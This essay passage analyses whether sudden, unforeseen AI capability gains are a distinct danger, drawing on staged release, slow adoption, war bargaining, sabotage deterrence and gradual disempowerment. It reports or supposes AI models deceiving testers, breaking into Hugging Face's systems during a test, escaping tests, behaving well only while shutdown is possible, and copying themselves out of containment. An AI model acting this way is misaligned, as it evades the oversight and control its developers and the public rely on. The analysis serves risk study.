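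Releasing models in steps also gives each one to attackers, so the policy needs a stopping point. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reported in October that Altman, the company's chief executive, still thought the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks for the sake of the benefits. He was replying to Anthropic's call for slower development. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for building smarter AI but limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a proposal in which each step up would have to wait for safeguards. Under the earlier policy, the steps themselves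 were supposed to show which safeguards were missing.

### Lessons that may not carry over

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, have a more basic objection to learning from weak systems. They argue that an AI that can't overpower its makers may behave well because it would gain nothing by rebelling. The first AI that can overpower them is in a new situation, and if it behaves badly, its makers may not get another try. MIRI's *The Problem* similarly argues that engineers usually make AI work by failing repeatedly and fixing what went wrong, but many of the problems that matter for a superhuman system don't appear in weaker, safer ones. Developers would therefore have to solve those problems on the "first critical try".

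The essay also warns that early evidence can mislead. The first models to attempt something dangerous, such as deceiving their testers, are likely to do it badly. Observers may conclude that the behaviour is harmless when the models are merely unskilled. Later models might quickly become good at it. MIRI gives the example of the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

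How damaging a sudden gain is depends on how many problems can appear in weak systems. Suppose a powerful AI will have 20 serious flaws unless someone finds them first, and each weaker generation reveals half of the remaining flaws that weak systems can show.

| Flaws that can appear in weak systems | Left after a jump | Left after four weaker generations |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 20 | about 3 |
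| 10 of 20 | 20 | about 11 |
| 0 of 20 | 20 | 20 |

Gradual progress leaves fewer flaws than a sudden jump, unless none of the flaws appear in weaker systems. But adding intermediate generations never removes the flaws that appear only in a strong system. If one such flaw is enough for a catastrophe, cutting the number of flaws from 20 to 3 may not prevent the catastrophe. A long run of successes could even do harm if it persuaded developers that no flaws were left.

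Some evidence suggests that lessons do carry over in less extreme cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that its tests had missed, so the company paused access, built new tests and safeguards from those failures, and later restored access. Release in steps is supposed to work this way, but it worked here because people noticed the failures and could still switch the model off, which MIRI thinks they won't be able to count on. OpenAI concedes part of this point in its account of its safety principles, which calls lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

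MIRI's objection is most serious for an AI that might take control from people. It matters much less for the tribunal or for ordinary cybercrime, where institutions get many tries and can recover from a damaging first failure. Even where early lessons are useless, a sudden gain still leaves people less time and less warning.

### Does slow adoption solve the problem?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that jumps in capability hardly matter, because people take so long to use them. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly. But a better method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had still done little to raise measured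 productivity, because factories had to be rearranged around production lines before they gained much.

Widespread use can also hide how little has changed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In medicine and other fields where errors can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further, often with good reason. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

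Slow adoption is a strong argument against predictions that a new model will abruptly replace most workers. A hospital that needs years to approve new software also has years to train its staff and find the software's faults. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use in the world, so the pace of progress in methods does not directly affect either.

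Slow average adoption is less reassuring when one user can do great harm. Even a tiny share of people using AI for hacking can cause problems for everyone else, and they don't have to pass a safety review, retrain staff or rebuild a factory first. A real attack would probably cost more than the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed in AISI's undefended test network, but an attacker could start the day they got access to a model like that.

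Slow adoption can make the adaptation gap worse, because defenders are slow too. A hospital that takes years to approve a diagnostic tool may also take years to replace an insecure computer system. If defenders in the worked example closed only half a unit a quarter, while attackers used the new capability at once, the unforeseen four-unit jump would produce a total gap of 54 unit-months instead of 30. Similarly, a claimant can ask a chatbot for help today without anyone's permission, but the tribunal can't let AI read its case files until lawyers, unions and ministers have agreed.

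A model can cause harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before the public had access to the models. A defender of the slow-adoption view could reasonably reply that giving a model tools and a route to the internet is already a kind of use, and that better controls would have stopped the break-in. But those defences must then be ready before the model is trained and tested, and hospitals' caution about buying software does nothing to provide them.

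Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulators to respond where AI spreads quickly. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. The example shows that institutions can learn quickly from a shock, but the new protections came after the damage, and that delay was acceptable because the markets survived.

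### Do people use the warnings they get?

A warning reduces damage only if people act on it. If defenders in the worked example had six months' notice of the jump but wasted the first three, the damage would rise from 9 to 18.

Cybersecurity provides a recent test. On 10 December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, that OpenAI was preparing for dangerous models and strengthening its tools for cyber defence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached "Critical", a more serious level than "High" for hacking ability in its safety rules. The public warning came almost eight months earlier, but it didn't prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before the August decision and showed that OpenAI's own test systems were not secure enough.

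After those two events, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also set up monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. The scale of these measures suggests that the company took the danger seriously. But a forecast alone had not prompted all of them, and much of the work followed an actual break-in, when the defenders were already behind.

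In October 2026, OpenAI called the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The problems it wanted them to fix included insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, all of which had persisted for decades. Security staff outside the AI companies have long known about these problems but have lacked the money, time or authority to make anyone else care. A more accurate forecast of the next model wouldn't necessarily give them any of these.

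Gradual progress can also weaken warnings. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* raises the possibility that people who have lived with AI for years without disaster will dismiss later concerns as alarmist. They would then waste most of a long warning period.

Developers sometimes act before anything has gone wrong. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no specific security incident had prompted it. In the worked example, six weeks is enough time to build about half a unit of defence. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much defence it will build in practice, or how much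 more capable the next model will be.

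## Sudden gains between rival states

People who study war call a change destabilising if it makes states more inclined to strike first or to escalate a dispute. By that standard, advance warning can make a gain in capability more dangerous, because a government that knows a year ahead about a rival's breakthrough can spend the year planning an attack. This differs from the case of a tribunal, which can use a year's warning of a flood of appeals to hire judges.

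### Why a state might fight before its rival gets stronger

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is what he calls a commitment problem. Suppose a state expects its rival to be much stronger next year. The rival can promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but next year it will have every reason to break that promise, and no court can enforce it.

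The declining state may then prefer to fight now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to invade. In 1914, German leaders were readier to risk a war because they worried that a stronger Russia would follow a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this fear was probably one of several causes of the war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when the declining state will fight. Let *d* be the fraction of the disputed prize that war would destroy, and *D* the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning. If the declining state is patient, it prefers to fight when

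*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states would save between them by avoiding war.

For example, suppose the prize yields 100 a year and war would permanently cut this to 80. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting now would get it 48 a year on average. Next year its rival's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 70%. The rival could then get 56 a year on average by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves the declining state with 44 at most, so it does better to attack now. This holds only if the rival's chance will rise by more than 25 points. If it were going to rise by 20, the declining state could still hope for 52 and would wait.

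Slower shifts leave more room for a deal because the rising state has more time to make concessions while it is still weak. Suppose both states value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's. Fighting now is worth a total of 960 to the declining state. If its rival gains all 30 points within a year, the best credible offer is the whole prize this year and 44 a year afterwards. That is worth 936, so the declining state attacks. If the 30 points come in three yearly steps of ten, the rival can offer the whole prize for three years and 44 a year afterwards. That is worth about 1,040, so peace is possible. An extremely patient state would still fight, because in the long run it would get 44 a year from peace, less than the 48 from fighting.

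States also bargain over things that make them stronger, such as land. In a model that Powell discusses, they never fight if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but they may fight if one concession includes a mountain pass that shifts it sharply. Advanced computer chips might be a modern equivalent, since selling them could strengthen the buyer in the next negotiation.

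### When nobody saw the jump coming

A state has this reason to attack only if it expects the shift, so a jump that everyone considers very unlikely gives the rival no reason to attack beforehand. Suppose the declining state gets 58 a year in peacetime and thinks the 30-point shift has a 2% chance of happening. The small chance of falling to 44 lowers its average to 57.7, still well above the 48 it could get by fighting. Attacking would pay only if it thought the shift at least 71% likely.

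The rival may still get a chance afterwards, because a new model doesn't strengthen an army on the day it finishes training. Fearon returned to the subject in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, an American research organisation that works on defence. He points out that an AI's brilliant idea for a weapon still has to get through factories, production processes and thousands of decisions about how to use it. If the rival finds out about the model in those months or years, the surprise in capability becomes an expected shift in power, and the commitment problem returns. The rival has much less time if the new capability is hacking.

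Unforeseen gains can also cause wars by leading states to misjudge each other's strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. At least one side had to be wrong. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Fearon argues that Japan couldn't win concessions by revealing this, because Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and a convincing explanation might have given away Japan's plans.

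A state with a secret lead in AI hacking would be in a similar position. The best way to prove its lead would be to show its rival the flaws in the rival's own software, which the rival would then fix. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, 99% of them still undefended. The model developed this ability without any direction from Anthropic's engineers, according to *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, Goldstein's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. A foreign government could easily have mistaken this ability for the result of a deliberate weapons programme.

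A sudden gain may leave leaders little time to correct such mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "filled with far more risks". In the paper's hypothetical version of the crisis, events happen ten times as fast, so it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. An AI breakthrough wouldn't necessarily impose such a deadline, but a government that learned overnight that its military networks were open to attack might act as if it faced one.

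A jump in hacking ability might also give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because a software flaw is useful only until someone fixes it. In Fearon's model, no peace agreement can hold if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Fearon doubts that leaders often face this extreme case, and thinks that smaller first-strike advantages mainly make other disputes harder to settle. In the RAND collection, Fearon adds that hacking could make attacks slightly less likely if both sides are good at it, since neither could be sure that its own weapons would work.

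Suspicion can outlast the shock of a sudden gain. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, notes that outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress hidden in data and private code. States that can't tell what a rival has tend to assume the worst. Kreps blames this kind of uncertainty for repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. A government whose intelligence services missed one jump would have good reason to ask what else they had missed, and its rival would find it very hard to prove that there was nothing else.

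### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

By Powell's condition, the more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to make it worth fighting.

| Share of the prize that fighting would destroy | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that makes fighting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2% | More than 2 points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 33% | More than 50 points |
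| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

A nuclear war would surely be in the last row. The shift in power might also be smaller than people fear. Fearon argues that even extremely capable AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, or block every way of delivering them. The opponent could add decoys, hide submarines or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. The attacker would also rely on thousands of uncertain steps that it could never test together. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

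A state loses far less through sabotage than through war, so it might resort to sabotage after a much smaller shift. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it assumes a fight to the finish. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), builds a proposal on this temptation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

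*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. States have attacked nuclear programmes in similar ways. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's.

MAIM's defenders argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They want to channel that impulse into a more stable system of deterrence. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports their prediction. In its simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome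 is that each sabotages the other. The possibility of sudden "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry worse. However, the states in the model carry out the sabotage, whereas MAIM is supposed to work mostly through threats.

Critics doubt that states could see enough for the threats to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that such schemes also assume outsiders can detect dangerous progress early enough that stopping it would still prevent smarter-than-human AI. Capability surprises are a serious problem for both assumptions. A foreign spy watching for new data centres could easily have missed a gain like DeepSeek's R1, which came from further training of an existing model. If even the developer doesn't expect a gain, its rivals can hardly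 threaten sabotage in time. They might also attack a harmless project by mistake.

Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, doubts that a threat to retaliate in kind would deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly lose its own AI project if it could destroy a better one. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence fails altogether if leaders consider losing their sovereignty worse than nuclear destruction.

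Other proposals rely less on catching a rival in time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. AGI Rideout, a strategy published by RAND, would make American AI systems harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Of these approaches, resilience depends least on forecasting, because a country can use spare data centres and secure communications whether or not it saw the attack coming. Both cost money, however, and may slow the country's own AI work.

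### Secrecy or openness?

Kreps makes the main case for openness. If uncertainty causes crises, governments need a rough idea of what their rivals can do. They could get it from published test results, disclosures about new models, and how much computing power developers use, without seeing the code. Kreps even suggests that fast, visible progress could be safer than a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

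The commitment problem gives a state that expects a decisive advantage a reason to hide it. A rival that sees the advantage coming can attack before it arrives, while one that knows nothing will stay at peace. Relying on secrecy is risky, because spies, leaks and defectors may reveal the secret at the worst moment. The rival would then learn both that a large shift was coming and that the other state had hidden it.

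Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than the technology itself. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might push states to attack first. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work raises a dilemma, because if attacks are more likely when leaders believe in very powerful AI, informing those leaders could itself be dangerous. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces, but admits that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to do so.

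Openness also carries military risks. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors checking one would learn secrets about the other, including weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example by using separate hardware. That could reassure rivals about how a state is using its AI, but they still wouldn't know how capable the next model will be.

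Openness is most likely to help if it shows that no decisive shift is coming, or that the shift will be slow enough to bargain over. Evidence of a large, imminent lead is more dangerous unless the leading state also offers something its rivals value and can rely on, such as continued access to the technology. Disclosing computing power use would help with gains from bigger training runs, but it would miss many gains from better training methods. Developers can also announce a capability and keep the method secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 with weaknesses they found in cryptography. Foreign governments then know they need to repair their defences, but they still have to guess how much the other side can do.

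## The case that gradual change is the greater danger

A sudden gain in capability at least gets people's attention. Some researchers worry more about AI gradually taking over work and decisions, roughly when forecasters expected it to, with no single step that would justify an emergency response. If this is the main danger, better forecasts of the next model's capabilities would do little to help, because the harm could occur even if progress were predictable.

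*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases do harm in a similar way, since no single emission matters much.

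In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake media have ruined public debate, criminals routinely break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. A society without those earlier problems might have survived the same blackouts.

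Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff and preferred it to a fast one, but still thought it could end badly. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* starts from the fact that AI is best at goals that can be measured quickly, because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep the ones that score well. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, for example, so a police force that used AI to improve its figures might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to correct them, and that AI would also be optimised for something easy to measure.

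### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI tried to take it. It begins by asking why economies, states and cultures treat people tolerably well today. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that all three depend on people to do the work, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that runs without human labour.

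Companies pay wages because they need workers. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the US economy, and Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of national income has been around 60% for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would make what those owners wanted.

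States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator depends on guards who might refuse an order, and an automated police force would remove that check. In some oil-rich states, the government already relies little on taxing its citizens, so it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and ignore everyone else. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work.

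Cultures need people to pass on ideas, so an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it has usually died out with them, which limits the damage it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such an ideology going with few human believers.

AI would then replace people in one role after another, as it becomes cheaper or better. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to a faster rival, a government fears falling behind other states, and a lonely person finds that a chatbot is more patient than anyone they know. The evidence that AI has improved smoothly at ordinary work tasks fits this account well.

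The welfare tribunal could change in this way without facing a flood of appeals. Suppose it starts using AI to summarise files because it has a backlog. The summaries are good, so it lets the AI draft routine decisions for judges to check. Most drafts need no changes, so the ministry stops replacing judges who retire. Eventually two judges are left, each signing about 25 decisions a day with no time to read the files. Claimants have waited less at every stage and taxpayers have saved money, but nobody decided that a machine should settle welfare appeals.

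When one institution fails, it can weaken the others that might correct it. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that weaken democratic governments' regulation of them, which helps them grow richer still. Even a successful remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody need be poor, but citizens would depend on the state for their income when it no longer needed their labour or taxes.

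Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", they lack that say and also struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. At the extreme, this could end in human extinction.

### Why people might not respond

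When change is gradual, people may be unable to tell when things went wrong. *What failure looks like* predicts that people will really get richer for a while, and that well-informed observers will disagree about whether the world is improving. The usual statistics could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, so a finance minister watching wages would see good news for most of the transition.

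People also get used to gradual change. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly. Suppose people's influence over important decisions falls by 4% a year, and governments react only to a fall of 10% or more in a single year. After 20 years, people have lost 56% of their influence and no government has reacted. A sudden loss of 15% would have made governments react immediately, although it would have left people with much more influence. A government that compared each year's level with the starting level would have reacted in year three.

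It may also be unclear who should act. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that when harm comes from the way AI fits into a whole society, responsibility is spread over so many people and organisations that the usual ways of holding someone to account stop working. A claimant who lost an appeal unfairly could blame the software company, the judge who signed the decision, or the minister who let the judges retire, and each could truthfully say that their part was small.

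By the time the harm is plain, going back may be very hard. Students won't spend years training for a job they expect AI to do, so human experts disappear, sometimes before AI is ready to replace them. A country that gives up AI on its own could fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more money a restriction costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

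### Do shocks lead to better policy?

If gradual harm provokes no response, a nasty surprise might be useful. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that most policies barely change for long periods and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) explain that officials can't pay attention to everything, so they respond too little to most problems and too much to the few that get their attention.

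Institutions strengthen the pattern because many people must agree before a proposal becomes a law or a budget. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) studied several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that this resistance to change was greater at the later stages of policymaking in all three countries. Other political scientists think governments respond more proportionately, but few would deny that a problem can go years without government attention.

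A disaster can move a problem to the top of the political agenda. Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", which are rare, sudden and harmful, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. One example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil pollution for years, but it passed a major law in 1990.

Birkland once thought such events help governments learn what went wrong, but later decided this was too simple. The main example in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) is the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks later, and many of its provisions had been on conservatives' wish lists for years. The official commission on the attacks was set up more than a year after them and reported in 2004, after the government had created the Department of Homeland Security. Some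 of the new rules addressed how the hijackers had succeeded, by improving passenger screening and cockpit doors, but people also used the attacks to promote almost every existing idea about aviation security.

Birkland (2009) also asks whether governments learn the right lessons. The United States rebuilt much of its emergency management after 2001, yet seemed unable to cope when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. And some shocks change very little. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else. Congress passed harsher penalties and paid for school security, largely because these were easy to legislate.

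People may not see an event as a failure if it does no visible damage. Supporters of nuclear power argued that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident showed that safety systems worked. A company whose AI escaped from a test without doing much harm could make the same argument.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a better comparison for a crisis that lasts. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) counts 11 US federal laws passed in response between March and the third quarter of 2020, including one worth $2 trillion. The laws paid for relief, testing and care, or made existing programmes more flexible, but none was designed to prevent another pandemic. That is understandable during an emergency, and DeLeo and colleagues thought deeper reforms would probably follow. Still, the response shows that a government can act fast and spend heavily without making the next crisis less likely.

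In these cases, shocks pushed governments to act but did much less to help them decide what to do. Officials in a hurry mostly used existing proposals, which is fine if the proposals are good.

A shock can also make things worse if the quick response to it is more dangerous than the shock itself. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, describes a hypothetical terrorist attack that uses AI and does serious but limited damage. The US government panics and bans the general release of new models, so the best ones are available only to AI companies and the security services. China responds with a secret programme of its own. Each side grows more afraid of the other, until one thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

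### Would people just let it happen?

A shock can prompt people to pass better laws only if they survive it and can still act. The worst outcomes of a sudden gain in AI capability, such as an AI taking control or a war between nuclear powers, might leave nobody able to do so. People also can't count on a smaller disaster happening first. Christiano notes that if people are good at stopping small AI failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

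Slow trends at least leave time to prepare, even if people waste much of it. Sometimes they use it well. Bird flu spread slowly for years in the 2000s, and the threat of a human pandemic led US officials to revise their emergency plans and the liability laws for vaccines. That virus did not cause a pandemic, so the plans were never tested in one.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out politics. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail how AI's effects reinforce one another, but say much less about the people who would fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than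 those earlier protesters did. Jedlička expects such conflict to begin well before AI can run a society, because people react to what they think is coming.

This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would gradually lose power without resisting, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments could use AI to predict unrest and suppress it. Unions therefore have far more bargaining power if they seek limits on AI now than if they wait until it can do their members' jobs.

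Countries might also take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union may be better placed than the United States to protect workers, while China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI. If several large economies kept people in important roles, other countries would have an example to follow. But if those economies grew much more slowly, competition could eventually weaken their protections.

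### When slow dependence meets a sudden jump

Gradual and sudden dangers can also combine. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis includes a sudden trigger, and the second half of *What failure looks like* describes how slow change could end in a quick collapse. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence, because such systems would behave well in training to get it. They would stay useful while people could still shut them down. If society came to depend on AI too heavily to recover from many systems failing together, these systems would have much less reason to behave well. A war or a major cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, and generals might find that their orders were not carried out.

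Dependence also makes ordinary failures worse, because a surprise of the same size does more damage where more of the work relies on AI. Suppose two tribunals each decide a thousand cases a month. One has enough judges for 900 and leaves 100 to AI, while the other has enough for 100 and leaves 900 to AI. Somebody then discovers a new way to manipulate the AI, and both tribunals have to switch it off for a month. The first falls 100 cases behind, which is a few days' work for its judges. The second falls 900 behind, which would take its judges nine months if they did nothing else.

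This also means that the adaptation gap after a jump depends on more than the jump itself. During years of smooth, popular automation, organisations could lay off the people who would have closed the gap.

### Comparing the two dangers

Most of these writers don't go so far as to say that gradual change is worse. Christiano thinks that fast progress aggravates the problems, but he is worried even if the world has several years. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give accumulating harms as much attention as sudden ones. Some people do give the gradual danger a very high probability. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. This is one person's judgement, which nobody can reliably check.

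| Test | Sudden, unforeseen gain | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse it? | Usually, if the harm is a backlog or a hacked network; not after a takeover or nuclear war | Fairly easily at first, but less so each year as skills and bargaining power disappear |
| Is there warning? | Little beforehand, though the damage may be obvious afterwards | Years of it, mixed with good news |
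| How easy is it to respond? | Governments want to act but may have to use whatever plan is ready | Governments have time to plan but little reason to hurry |
| How bad is the worst case? | Extinction or permanent loss of control, perhaps very quickly | Extinction or permanent loss of control, probably over decades |

The worst cases of sudden and gradual change are about equally bad, so they don't settle which is more dangerous. Sudden gains look worse for harms that people can recover from. The tribunal would rather have eight years to adjust than one spring, even if it did nothing for the first five years. The argument that gradual change is more dangerous is strongest for permanent harms, and it depends on whether people would use the extra chances to prevent those harms.

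Suppose a government has a 5% chance each year of noticing a slow loss of influence and stopping it. If the years are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 years. But the same lobbying and reassuring statistics may prevent action every year, in which case the chance over 20 years could stay close to 5%. A sudden shock might give the government only one chance to act, but with the whole country demanding action, perhaps it would have a 50% chance of success. On these made-up numbers, gradual change is far more dangerous than the shock if the same obstacles persist, although it would be safer if the years were independent.

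Real governments are somewhere in between, since elections and protests do sometimes change what is possible. Better measurement could help as well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complicated laws have become. If a statistics office published these figures every year against a fixed starting point, a slow trend would be harder to mistake for normal life. Someone would still have to decide in advance what level was too high.

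## Whether unpredictability is a separate safety problem

A slow loss of influence can do enormous harm without surprising anyone. To treat surprise as a hazard in its own right, a defender of the argument has to show that unexpected capability gains do damage even when users are honest and models do what people want. That claim is the third of the argument's four premises, and the one most open to the objection that "unpredictability" is a new name for problems people already work on.

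### Telling one problem from another

A safety problem is separate from others if it can occur without them, has its own causes, and needs remedies that we wouldn't find by working on the others. Misuse and misalignment are clearly separate by this standard. A fraudster can do harm with a perfectly obedient model, and a model with the wrong goals can harm honest users. Greed explains why people commit fraud but not why training sometimes gives a model the wrong goals, and catching fraudsters doesn't correct those goals.

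Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a similar standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, which need not share causes or safeguards, and they do not list surprise as a separate category.

### Four cases

Better forecasts of AI capabilities wouldn't put an end to crime, because people can do harm with a completely predictable system. Suppose banks have known for two years exactly how well a model can imitate voices, and a criminal uses it to phone pensioners in their grandchildren's voices. The banks have had time to insist on calling customers back before large transfers, so most attempts fail, but a few people still lose their savings.

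An unpredictable system can cause harm even when its developer means well, no criminal is involved and the model does as it is told. The welfare tribunal received thirty thousand extra appeals under these conditions. Most of those claimants had a fair case, so the surprise also exposed thousands of wrong decisions, and the net harm is smaller than one would guess from the backlog. But the backlog delayed decisions for people who needed them quickly to pay the rent.

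In a third case, the system is misaligned but everyone knows its abilities. It would copy itself to another computer if it could, but engineers know for certain that it can't escape from a machine with no network connection, so they can keep it on one. If they know instead that the system could escape any containment, that knowledge helps only if they decide not to build it.

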